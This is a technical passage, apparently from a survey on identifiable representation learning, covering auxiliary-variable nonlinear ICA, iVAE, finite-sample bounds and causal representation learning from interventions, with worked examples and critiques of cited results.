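A few labels also helped. With labels for 100 images, a linear correction applied after training reduced the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and 1,000 labels brought it to 0.15. But *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with every factor labelled, penalising all statistical dependence between the parts of a representation fails when the factors are correlated, because accurate coordinates for correlated factors must also be correlated. The paper proposes penalising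 only the dependence that remains after accounting for the factor values.

### Noisy and mislabelled pairs

Every theorem above assumes that a shared factor is exactly shared, or that the model has exactly the right distribution of changes, but pairs collected in practice will contain mistakes. Suppose each coordinate has variance 1, and a factor takes an independent new value in a fraction p of the pairs. Its average squared difference within a pair is then 2p. If size is supposed to be shared but 5% of the pairs are wrong, the average for size is 0.10. For a background colour that changes in half the pairs it is 1.00, so size is still the more stable of the two. But for a watermark that changes in only 3% of pairs, it is 0.06. An encoder with room for one shared coordinate, trained to make the two views agree, would get closer agreement by encoding the watermark instead of size.

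Pairs with a small error rate can still separate the wanted factor from an unwanted one, but only if the unwanted factor changes more often than the wanted one changes by mistake. Systematic errors are worse than random ones. If size changes whenever colour does, collecting more pairs only repeats the mistake, as in the experiment with incomplete labels.

Recent theory has mainly dealt with imperfect assumptions by proving weaker results. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) identifies concepts by comparing classes of observations, and aims to recover a class's concepts as a group when it cannot separate them individually. In its results for the class "age", skin, eyes and face shape remain entangled. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies noise that depends on the latent factors, without using pairs.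 It proves exact recovery when the noise is small enough and the mixing is sparse, and approximate recovery of the space spanned by the factors when the exact conditions fail. For data gathered under interventions, *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) relaxes several common assumptions, including that each intervention alters exactly one factor. It can then separate blocks of factors, but the factors within each block may remain mixed.

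## How does an auxiliary variable identify independent components?

An auxiliary variable can identify factors even if none of them stays fixed between observations. Suppose the drawn images arrive in batches, each image labelled with its batch number, which is the auxiliary variable u. Sizes vary widely in one batch and very little in the next, and the spread of colours also changes between batches, but in a different pattern. Nobody has recorded any object's size or colour, or how the batches differ.

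In a batch where size and colour are independent standard normal variables, the two blends produced by a 45-degree rotation are also independent of each other. If size has a variance of 4 in a second batch and colour still has a variance of 1, the covariance of the blends in that batch is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are dependent. Since the same mixing function produced both batches, an observer who expects independent factors in each can reject the rotation.

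### The model

In their 2019 paper, Hyvärinen and colleagues put this idea in a general form. There are n factors and a smooth, invertible but otherwise arbitrary mixing function, x = g(z). Given u, the factors are independent, so the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term per factor:

log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + q_n(z_n, u).

The function qᵢ describes how the distribution of factor i depends on u. The factors may be dependent overall. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example with two signals, each a function of the same u plus its own noise. The signals are dependent because both depend on u, but for any fixed u only their separate noises vary.

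Many quantities can serve as u, including the time of a recording, the sound that goes with an image, the stimulus in a brain experiment or a class label. But u cannot be something computed from x. Suppose x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and we choose u = x₁. Given u, z₁ equals u − z₂, so each factor determines the other and they are no longer independent. If a function of x were enough, we could identify the factors without extra information, which the impossibility results rule out.

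### Training a classifier to find the factors

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced the first method of this kind, time-contrastive learning (TCL), for signals whose distribution changes over time. TCL divides a recording into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), which uses the dependence between neighbouring time points. The 2019 paper's generalized contrastive learning covers both models.

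| Method | Auxiliary variable u | Task of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive | Time segment | Name the segment an observation came from |
| Permutation-contrastive | Previous observation | Tell true neighbours from randomly paired observations |
| Generalized contrastive | Any suitable variable, such as a label | Tell true pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones |

The general algorithm has four steps:

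1. Collect observations with their auxiliary variables, (x, u).
2. Make a second data set by shuffling the values of u, so that each x has the u of some random observation.
3. Train a network to tell the two data sets apart. It computes a score r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψ_n(h_n(x), u), and gives 1/(1 + e^(−r)) as the probability that the pair is a true one.
4. Discard the functions ψᵢ and keep the hidden units h₁(x), …, h_n(x) as the learned coordinates.

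For the drawn images, the network would learn to judge whether an image plausibly belongs to the batch it is paired with. For example, a very large object is evidence that the image does not belong to a batch in which sizes vary little.

The score in step 3 must have a separate term for each hidden unit, which combines that unit with u but not with the other units. A network that combined the hidden units freely could classify equally well from any invertible mixture of the factors.

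### Why the hidden units match the factors

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is the log of how much more likely a pair is in the true data set than in the shuffled one, r(x, u) = log p(x | u) − log p(x). Rewriting both densities in terms of z adds the same correction for the mixing function to each, and the two corrections cancel. This gives

ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψ_n(h_n(x), u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + q_n(z_n, u) − log p(z).

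Write yⱼ for the hidden unit hⱼ(x), and treat each true factor as an unknown function of y₁, …, y_n. The aim is to show that each factor depends on only one of them. Differentiate both sides with respect to yⱼ and then with respect to a different unit yₖ. The left side becomes zero, because each of its terms contains only one hidden unit. The right side gives

Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · (∂zᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²zᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = a quantity that does not depend on u,

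where qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of qᵢ with respect to the factor.

For a given pair of hidden units, this is a linear equation with 2n unknowns: n products of first derivatives and n mixed second derivatives. The unknowns do not depend on u, so each value of u gives another equation for the same unknowns. With 2n + 1 values, we can subtract the first equation from each of the others, which leaves 2n equations with zero on the right. If these are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. Then (∂zᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂zᵢ/∂yₖ) = 0 for any two hidden units, so zᵢ cannot depend on both. The factors are therefore identifiable up to permutation and an invertible function of each.

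### The variability assumption

The proof needs u to affect the factors in sufficiently varied ways. Hyvärinen and colleagues state this as the assumption of variability. Collect the derivatives into a vector with 2n entries,

w(z, u) = (q₁′, …, q_n′, q₁″, …, q_n″).

At every point z, there must be 2n + 1 values u₀, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n differences w(z, uⱼ) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent. This is the one assumption of their theorem that they do not consider weak or natural. Because it requires 2n + 1 distinct values of u, a data set with ten class labels could support at most four factors. It also fails if any factor has the same distribution for every u, because that factor's entries in the differences are then all zero.

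It can fail even if u affects every factor. Suppose there are two factors, both normal with mean 0, and u changes only their variances, σ₁² and σ₂². Apart from terms without zᵢ, qᵢ is −zᵢ²/(2σᵢ²), so qᵢ′ = −zᵢ/σᵢ² and qᵢ″ = −1/σᵢ². The vector is then

w = −(1/σ₁²)(z₁, 0, 1, 0) − (1/σ₂²)(0, z₂, 0, 1).

At any given point, the two vectors on the right are fixed and u changes only their weights. The differences therefore span at most two dimensions, however many batches are added, but the assumption requires four.

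### What changing variances still identify

When only the variances change, the theory of time-contrastive learning still gives a useful result. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the hidden units recover the squares of the factors up to an invertible matrix A and a constant,

(z₁², z₂²) = A h(x) + c.

For two factors, this takes three batches in which the inverse variances change in two independent directions. Variances of (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) meet this condition. With variances of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the inverse variances change in only one direction, and the two rotated blends are independent in every batch, so the data cannot rule them out.

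Linear ICA can then remove the matrix A, because the squares are not normally distributed and are independent within each batch. Only the sign of each factor is still missing. Since the mixing function is invertible, the observations with z₁ = 0 form a boundary that divides the possible observations into two halves. Taking the positive root of z₁² in one half and the negative root in the other recovers z₁, up to an overall sign. Two normal factors with changing variances are therefore identifiable even though the variability assumption fails, so the assumption is sufficient for identification but not necessary. However, Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that recovering the signs this way may be very difficult in practice.

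Simulations of TCL used 20 factors and segments of 512 points, with the scale of each factor changing at random between segments. Each method's score was the correlation between the true and recovered |zᵢ|, which replaces the square because the factors had Laplace distributions. TCL did reasonably well with nonlinear mixing, while the three other methods failed. Results improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing network.

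Hyvärinen and Morioka also applied TCL to magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine people at rest. A simple classifier then used the learned features to distinguish between sound, images, touch and no stimulus in other sessions. It was more accurate with these features than with those from the other methods. This is evidence that the features were useful, but not that each one matched a single source in the brain, since nobody knows the true sources.

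### The identifiable variational autoencoder

The classifiers find factors but do not model the data, so they cannot generate new images. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, obtained both with a variational autoencoder they called iVAE. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the learned coordinates follow one fixed distribution, often a standard normal. In iVAE their distribution depends on u:

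p(zᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)].

Such distributions form an exponential family. The functions T, called sufficient statistics, depend only on the factor, and u sets their weights λ. Qᵢ is a fixed baseline, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A normal distribution in which only the variance changes with u has one statistic, z² (k = 1). If the mean changes too, it has two, z and z² (k = 2). A small network computes the weights from u and is trained with the encoder and decoder to make the observed x likely given u.

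Khemakhem and colleagues proved that if the weights change in nk independent directions across nk + 1 values of u, a perfect fit recovers the statistics up to an unknown invertible matrix A and a constant vector c: T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c, where the tildes mark the learned versions. The proof is simpler than the one for classifiers. The log densities are linear in the weights, so subtracting the equation for one value of u from the others leaves a linear system that relates the true statistics to the learned ones.

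Two further theorems reduce A to a permutation, under some smoothness conditions. One covers families with k ≥ 2, and the other covers k = 1 when the statistic is not monotonic (it does not always rise or always fall). The square is such a statistic, so changing variances are again enough. But if only the means of normal factors change, the statistic is z itself, and A cannot be reduced to a permutation. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns a batch with means (1, 0) into one with means (0.71, 0.71). The variances remain equal and the factors remain independent, so the rotated model fits this and every other batch just as well.

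| What changes with u | Values of u needed | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Any densities that satisfy the variability assumption | 2n + 1 | Order, and an invertible function of each factor |
| Mean and variance of normal factors | 2n + 1 | The same |
| Variance only | n + 1 | The same |
| Mean only | n + 1 | An unknown invertible matrix |

The second row conflicts with a remark by Hyvärinen and colleagues that normal distributions with changing mean and variance are also too simple for their theorem. The remark appears to be a mistake. The first and second derivatives of z are (1, 0), and those of z² are (2z, 2). These vectors are not proportional, so each factor contributes two dimensions and the variability assumption can hold.

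The mean-only case also arises when u is the previous observation. If each factor is a Gaussian time series, its past changes only the mean of its present value. PCL can still separate such factors if their autocorrelations differ, because its score compares each hidden unit only with that unit's own past. But if size and colour both keep 80% of their previous value and add equal amounts of Gaussian noise, their rotated blends behave the same way, so the rotation is undetectable.

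iVAE assumes more about the factors than the classifier theorem does, because it requires them to follow an exponential family distribution with a known number of statistics. It assumes less about the observations, allowing noise with a known distribution and more observed variables than factors. The classifier theorem requires equal numbers of observed variables and factors, and no noise. iVAE is therefore better suited to images, which have far more pixels than factors. The published version of the iVAE paper also claimed a result for discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim.

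In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 points, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two versions designed for disentanglement failed to recover the factors. iVAE did slightly better than TCL on similar data, and much better on data designed so that the mean of one observed variable shifted enough between segments for a classifier to identify the segment from that variable alone. TCL achieved high accuracy on these data without separating the factors. iVAE could not rely on that one variable because it had to model the whole distribution.

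The guarantee for iVAE's training method also requires the encoder's family of distributions to include the true distribution of z given x and u. The encoder in the experiments treated the coordinates of z as independent normal variables, but with a nonlinear decoder the true distribution generally does not have this form. The high MCC suggests that the approximation was good enough on this data.

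### Where the assumptions can fail

Independence given u is hard to guarantee. If u is age, for example, height and foot length are still correlated within every age group. Researchers can check whether the learned coordinates are dependent within groups. If they are, either the assumption is false or the training has failed. Self-sufficient ICA instead gives each factor its own auxiliary variable. Once that variable is known, the other factors and their auxiliary variables must not help predict the factor. Factors that cause one another need methods based on interventions.

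The mixing function must also be invertible, or at least never give two settings of the factors the same image. If one object completely hides another, the image contains no information about the hidden object's colour, and no value of u can recover it. The classifier theorem also requires invertible hidden units. Hyvärinen and colleagues did not enforce this in their simulations with five factors, and their method still performed about as well as TCL. They hope the requirement is only technical.

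All these theorems assume that the number of factors is known. In an extension of TCL, the network has fewer hidden units than there are observed variables and recovers only the factors whose distribution changes over time, but this still requires knowing how many such factors there are. If shape and colour have the same distribution in every batch, u provides no information for separating them, even if it identifies size.

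Some researchers have tried to weaken the requirements on u. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Yang and others that restricts the mixing function so that u needs fewer values. They also suggest that their own sparsity condition could remove the requirement on the number of values entirely. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) covers the case where some of the latent factors are observed and can serve as u for the others. It keeps a variability condition of the same form and assumes that the observed factors do not affect x directly. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) belongs to a line of work that uses no auxiliary variable and relies instead on the pattern of how strongly each factor influences each observed variable.

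### How much data is enough?

The theorems above assume unlimited data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) gives the first analysis of generalized contrastive learning with a limited number of observations, N. It bounds the average squared size of the mixed second derivatives ∂²zᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ, which should all be zero. The bound falls roughly as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as much data, until the network's approximation error dominates.

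Small mixed second derivatives are not a sufficient measure of success, because these derivatives are also zero for a rotation such as z₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2. The products of first derivatives must also be small to exclude rotations. The proof's equations contain those products, so the same argument may well bound them.

The analysis also predicts a trade-off in network size. A larger network can represent the best score more accurately, but it needs more data. Lyu and Fu tested this with two factors and five time segments, the minimum that the variability assumption allows. With 5,000 or 10,000 observations, recovery improved as they widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer, and then declined. The pattern was similar in recordings of electrical brain activity, where they used the learned features to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The prediction error began to rise beyond 128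 units per layer.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, presents a much faster rate. To reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of observations should be proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Δ is the KL divergence between the factor distributions for the two most similar values of u. Halving the error would take four times as much data, and doubling the number of factors would take about twice as much. The paper presents this scaling as both sufficient and necessary, up to a constant.

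Both halves of this result have problems. For sufficiency, the only condition on u is that Δ is positive, which is much weaker than the variability assumption. If size has a different distribution in every batch but shape and colour never change, Δ is positive, yet no amount of data can separate shape from colour. For necessity, the proof uses a collection of problems that share one mixing function and differ only in how the factor means shift. The inverse of that function recovers the factors perfectly in all of them, so a learner doesn't need to identify which problem it has been given.

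The simulations do not settle the matter either. In one experiment, Jiang reports that reaching an error of 0.10 took exactly 500 observations per factor for 10, 20, 30 and 50 factors. In another, the required number fell from 25,000 to 2,500 as Δ rose from 0.5 to 5, close to the predicted inverse relationship. But the error barely changed with the amount of data. Going from 500 to 10,000 observations should have reduced it by 78%, but in the best of 15 training set-ups, the fitted trend implies a reduction of about 0.4%.

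Jiang attributes this to the difficulty of training the networks. As evidence, Jiang reports that the error did fall with more data when training started near the true solution, but only from 0.58 to 0.51. Jiang's rule of thumb is that an error of 0.10 requires 500n/Δ observations, or 5,000 for ten factors and Δ = 1. In a separate test with those settings, the error was between 0.53 and 0.65, and was higher after 20,000 training steps than after 1,000.

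## What do interventions on the factors identify?

Knowing which batch an image came from does not make its factors independent if one of them causes another. Suppose the drawing program now tends to make larger objects redder, according to

z₁ = n₁ (size),  z₂ = z₁ + n₂ (colour).

The noise variables n₁ and n₂ are independent standard normals that stand for everything else that affects size and colour. Size and colour now have a correlation of 0.71, so an algorithm that looks for independent coordinates cannot return them. It can return n₁ and n₂, which are size and "colour minus size". *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) points out that these fit the data just as well, because a second drawing program could take n₁ and n₂ as inputs and work out the colour before drawing.

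Causal representation learning tries to recover causally related factors and a graph in which an arrow from size to colour means that size directly affects colour. This requires interventions, because a single dataset is not enough. Even if size and colour could be measured directly, the dataset would show only that they are correlated, not which one affects the other.

In a causal model, the joint density is a product with one term, or mechanism, per factor:

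p(z) = p₁(z₁ | parents of z₁) × … × p_d(z_d | parents of z_d).

The parents of a factor are its direct causes. An intervention replaces one factor's mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms alone. There are two main kinds:

- A *soft* (or imperfect) intervention replaces pᵢ(zᵢ | parents) with a different mechanism qᵢ(zᵢ | parents), which may still depend on the parents.
- A *hard* (or perfect) intervention replaces it with qᵢ(zᵢ), which does not. In the special case of a *do* intervention, the factor takes a constant value.

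An intervention on size also changes the colours, because colour still depends on size, but the rule linking them stays the same.

### Counterfactual pairs and separate datasets

In a counterfactual pair, both images come from the same draw of the noise, one without the intervention and one with it. For example, n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0.5 give an object of size 1 and colour 1.5. If a hard intervention sets colour to −1, the second image has size 1 and colour −1. Such a pair resembles one with a shared factor, except that changing one factor also changes the factors it causes. If the intervention sets size to 3 instead, colour becomes 3.5, and only the noise n₂ stays the same.

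In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved that such pairs identify both the factors and the graph, up to a permutation of the factors and an invertible function of each. The interventions must be hard and target one factor at a time, but the targets can be unlabeled. On simple images, including simulated scenes of a robot handling objects, their models reliably recovered the factors and the causal structure.

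Paired observations are hard to get. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of learning, notes that earlier work often assumes that both observations in a pair have the same noise. A simulator can ensure this by reusing its random numbers, but most experiments have no way to hold the noise fixed. A biologist who alters a gene in one dish of cells has no cell in another dish that is identical except for that gene. The experiment therefore produces one dataset per condition, with no correspondence between individual observations.

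Separate datasets are easier to collect but contain less information, because the learner can compare only their distributions. Suppose one dataset comes from the undisturbed drawing program. The other comes from a hard intervention that draws colour from a standard normal distribution. Now define two false factors,

w₁ = (z₁ − 2z₂)/√5,  w₂ = −(2z₁ + z₂)/√5.

In the undisturbed data, w₁ is standard normal and w₂ equals w₁ plus independent standard normal noise. Under the intervention, w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normals. The same is true of size and colour, so these two datasets cannot distinguish the false factors from the true ones. Counterfactual pairs can distinguish them, because an intervention on colour leaves size fixed but changes w₁. A third dataset, from an intervention that changes the variance of size, would also rule out these false factors. This is why theorems about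 separate datasets usually require at least one intervention on every factor.

### A hard and a soft intervention on the same factor

Suppose the mixing is linear and the learner has three datasets, one undisturbed, one with an intervention on size and one with an intervention on colour. Consider the learned factors

ẑ₁ = z₁,  ẑ₂ = z₂ + cz₁,

where c is some number. The learned size is correct, but the learned colour contains some size unless c = 0.

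In the undisturbed data, ẑ₂ = (1 + c)ẑ₁ + n₂. The intervention on size changes the distribution of ẑ₁ but leaves this equation unchanged. Both datasets therefore fit a model in which ẑ₁ causes ẑ₂, whatever the value of c. Only the third dataset can rule out values of c, and whether it does depends on the kind of intervention.

A hard intervention on colour gives z₂ = m, where m is new noise independent of size. The learned colour is then ẑ₂ = cẑ₁ + m. Its covariance with the learned size is c, because size has a variance of 1. A hard intervention should make the learned colour independent of the learned size, so c must be 0 and the learned colour is the true colour.

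Now suppose a soft intervention halves the effect of size on colour, so that z₂ = 0.5z₁ + n₂. The learned colour becomes ẑ₂ = (0.5 + c)ẑ₁ + n₂. This looks like a soft intervention on ẑ₂ that reduces the effect of ẑ₁ from 1 + c to 0.5 + c. Every value of c fits all three datasets, so the learned colour may include any multiple of size, and more data from the same interventions would not determine c.

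Researchers call this identification up to ancestors. Each learned factor may be a linear mixture of the true factor and its direct and indirect causes. Size has no causes in this example, so it is still identifiable up to scale.

A soft intervention that changes only the noise in colour is even less informative. The effect of size on colour is then 1 in all three datasets, and choosing c = −1 makes the two learned factors independent in each, so the learner cannot tell whether size affects colour.

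### From linear to general mixing

The first results covered the simplest case, in which both the mixing and the causal relationships are linear. Squires and others (2023) proved that one hard intervention per factor is enough to identify the factors up to permutation and rescaling. They also proved that soft interventions identify the factors up to ancestors, and showed that nothing better is possible for linear Gaussian models without further assumptions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) extended both results to arbitrary causal relationships while keeping the mixing linear. The main condition is that an intervention must affect the target and its parents in different enough ways. In a linear Gaussian model, this condition holds if the intervention changes the weight of every parent, but not if it changes only the noise.

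*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the mixing function to be a polynomial. A single factor is enough to illustrate the first of the proof's two steps. Suppose the true and learned mixing functions are both quadratic. Since they produce the same observations, the learned factor ẑ and its square ẑ² must both be polynomials of degree at most 2 in the true factor z. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be a linear function of z plus a constant. With several factors, the same reasoning shows that ẑ equals z multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, plus a constant vector.

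The second step uses a *do* intervention. The algorithm requires one learned coordinate to be constant throughout the intervened dataset. That coordinate is a weighted sum of the factors. All the factors except the intervention's target still vary freely, so their weights must be zero, and the coordinate depends only on the target.

This argument works for any dependence between the factors, even a cyclic one. It can also apply without an experiment, because selecting all the images with one background colour from an ordinary collection gives a dataset in which one factor is constant. The theorem covers this case as long as the other factors vary in every direction. For mixing functions that are not polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, which requires many *do* interventions that each set the same factor to a different value.

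Buchholz and others (2023) allowed any smooth invertible mixing function, but kept the causal relationships linear with Gaussian noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues removed both restrictions. With two factors, undisturbed data and one hard intervention on each factor are enough to identify them. The hardest part of the proof is ruling out solutions that assign each dataset to the wrong factor, for example by attributing the intervention on size to the learned colour. They show that this can happen only if the old and new mechanisms are fine-tuned to each other, which they rule out by assumption.

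With more factors, their theorem needs two different hard interventions on each one. The learner has to know which datasets share a target, but not what the target is. It might know this if an experimenter runs the same procedure at two settings. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) calls such datasets "paired", but they are not counterfactual pairs, since no observation in one corresponds to an observation in the other.

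The most general result in the 2024 paper by Varici and colleagues does not require knowing which datasets share a target, as long as undisturbed data are also available. It also does not require the faithfulness assumption, which rules out causal influences that exactly cancel each other.

| Result | Mixing function | Causal relationships | Interventions per factor | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
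| Squires and others | Linear | Linear, Gaussian | One hard | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One hard | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One soft | Mixing with ancestors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One *do* | Order, scale and shift |
| Buchholz and others | General | Linear, Gaussian | One hard | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | Any | Two hard, with known pairing | Order, and an invertible function of each factor |
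| Varici and colleagues | General | Any | Two hard, with unknown pairing | The same |

The ambiguity in the last two rows is the smallest possible in the general setting. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that more interventional data cannot determine the order of the factors or the scale on which each is measured. But the strength of each arrow, measured by a KL divergence, is the same in all equivalent solutions.

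One test of the two-factor theorem used 50 simulated systems with linear Gaussian causes and a neural network as the mixing function. For each system, a separate model was fitted for every combination of graph and intervention targets. In most cases the correct combination gave the highest likelihood on new data. Only the correctly specified models had an MCC close to 1, so models with the wrong graph or targets generally failed to recover the factors.

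### A proof from score functions

Varici and colleagues base their proofs on the score function, s(z) = ∇ log p(z). This is the list of derivatives of the log density, with one entry per factor. The argument for a general mixing function and known pairing goes as follows:

1. Take two datasets from different hard interventions on the same factor, say colour, with new densities q(z₂) and q̃(z₂). All the other mechanisms are the same in both datasets, so they cancel when we subtract one log density from the other. This leaves log q(z₂) − log q̃(z₂), which depends on colour alone. The difference between the two scores is therefore zero in every entry except colour's.
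2. Now consider any candidate coordinates ẑ. Changing from z to ẑ adds the same correction to both log densities, so the corrections also cancel. By the chain rule, entry i of the new score difference is (∂z₂/∂ẑᵢ) times the derivative of log q(z₂) − log q̃(z₂) with respect to z₂.
3. If the two interventions are sufficiently different, that last derivative is nonzero almost everywhere. Entry i is then zero everywhere only if colour does not depend on ẑᵢ.
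4. Choose the coordinates that give the fewest nonzero entries over all the pairs of datasets. Every pair must have at least one, because each true factor has to depend on some learned coordinate. The true factors achieve exactly one per pair, so the best solution must do so too.

Each true factor is then a function of a single learned coordinate. No two factors can share a coordinate, because otherwise the learned representation would not be invertible. The factors are therefore identifiable up to permutation and an invertible function of each.

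For example, suppose the two interventions give colour normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. The score difference in the true coordinates is (0, −0.75z₂). After a 45-degree rotation it is (0.53z₂, −0.53z₂), which has two nonzero entries instead of one, so the algorithm rejects the rotation.

The undisturbed data let us recover the graph. When we compare them with data from a hard intervention on colour, the original mechanism p(z₂ | z₁) does not cancel. It depends on both size and colour, so both entries of the score difference are nonzero. For an intervention on size, only the size entry is nonzero. This asymmetry shows that the arrow runs from size to colour.

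This also explains why soft interventions are weaker. Two soft mechanisms for colour can both depend on size, so the size entry of their score difference may be nonzero even in the true coordinates. When it is, counting nonzero entries no longer isolates colour.

The scores have to be estimated from the observations. One can train a classifier to distinguish two datasets, as in generalized contrastive learning, because the optimal classifier gives the ratio of their densities. If the pairing is unknown, the algorithm tries every possible pairing, and Varici and colleagues prove that the wrong ones have no solution. This works in theory but scales poorly, since ten factors already have about 3.6 million possible pairings.

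### Less controlled interventions

Outside the laboratory, hard interventions on single factors are rare. The factors may affect each other differently in two hospitals or two seasons, but each factor still depends on its causes. If these differences act as soft interventions, some ambiguity is unavoidable, even when the causal relationships are nonlinear. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) showed that a factor can remain mixed with any parent that "surrounds" it, meaning a parent that also directly affects all of the factor's children.

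Suppose size affects colour and colour affects brightness, but size has no direct effect on brightness. Identification up to ancestors would allow the learned brightness to contain both size and colour. If the relationships are sufficiently nonlinear and the mixing is linear, one soft intervention per factor identifies colour up to scale, because a learned colour that contained size would make brightness appear to depend directly on size, which would add an arrow to the graph. The learned brightness may still contain colour, its only parent, but not size. In the two-factor example, nonlinearity does not remove the ambiguity, because colour affects no other factor and so mixing size into it adds no arrow.

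Varici and colleagues respond that, in the nonlinear case, soft interventions still identify the full graph and yield learned factors with the same conditional independences as the true ones. That may be enough for a scientist who mainly wants to know what causes what, but not for a disentangled representation, in which the brightness coordinate should not also encode colour.

Interventions may also change several factors at once, and the learner may not know which. The score argument suggests that this is manageable when comparing datasets isolates the intervention on a single factor. The score change from intervening on both size and colour is the sum of the changes from intervening on each. If one dataset has a new mechanism for size, and another has the same new mechanism for size plus a new one for colour, comparing them isolates the intervention on colour. If every intervention changes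 size and colour together, no such comparison is available. Bing and others (2024) proved identification from *do* interventions on several factors when the mixing is linear and additional sparsity conditions hold. Jin and Syrgkanis gave sufficient conditions for soft interventions.

The sum is useful even if nobody recovers the factors. Varici and colleagues show that the same sum holds for the scores of the observations, after allowing for the mixing function. Researchers could therefore use data on each intervention alone to predict the distribution under an untested combination, such as two drugs given together.

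Work from 2026 relaxes the requirements further but reaches weaker conclusions, such as the block-level recovery in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) addresses the related problem of predicting a target, such as a diagnosis, in new environments. Its method chooses among three possible causal structures by checking which one implies a stable relationship that the learned features can satisfy without losing predictive information. The method predicts well on several image benchmarks, but it isn't designed to recover the individual factors.

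### Does an identified model predict new interventions?

One reason to want causal factors is to predict what will happen when someone changes them. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that identifiability does not guarantee that we can make such predictions. Their example has three possible actions and two normal variables, each with a variance of 1. We can again call the variables size and colour, and size affects colour.

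| Action | Mean size | Mean colour | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose a learner sees linear mixtures of size and colour with no intervention, under a hard intervention on size, and under a hard intervention on colour. The theorem of Squires et al. implies that the learner can identify both factors up to order and scale, along with the arrow from size to colour.

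The third action gives size the same distribution as the first, so it looks like the same intervention on size. The identified model predicts a mean colour of 0.5, but the actual mean is 1.

In this example, the failed prediction is the only evidence that the third action also changed the mechanism for colour, and so was not an intervention on size alone. If we defend the model by requiring its prediction to come true before an action counts as an intervention on size, then no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data counts as valid.

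To address this, they propose specifying in advance which actions count as which interventions, and making assumptions about all possible actions, not only the observed ones. If every available action changes the mechanism of just one factor, an identified model gives valid predictions under one of the interpretations they study. The identifiability theorems therefore still hold despite the objection, but predicting the effects of new actions requires an additional assumption that the training data cannot confirm.

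The problem is smaller inside a neural network. Jørgensen and colleagues regard networks as an exception, because a network is built as a causal model and setting a neuron's activation has a clear meaning. It is much less clear what counts as an intervention on a language model's honesty. Developers could try to increase honesty through several training procedures, each of which might also change other properties in different ways.

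### A test on a real optical system

Most causal representation learning methods have been tested on data that their designers simulated to match the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a small physical device with known factors. A light source with adjustable red, green and blue brightness shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The three brightness levels and two polariser angles are the latent factors, and the observations are camera images and sensor readings.

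The mixing is simple by the standards of real images. Pixel values are roughly linear in the brightness settings until the image is overexposed, and the polarisers dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. Reflections around the edge of the image reveal the individual angles, so different settings produce different images. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five factors. The main complication is noise from the flickering light source and the sensors, because the polarisers make this noise stronger or weaker.

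Gamella and colleagues tested three methods with five random seeds each. They repeated the tests on data from a noise-free simulator of the device.

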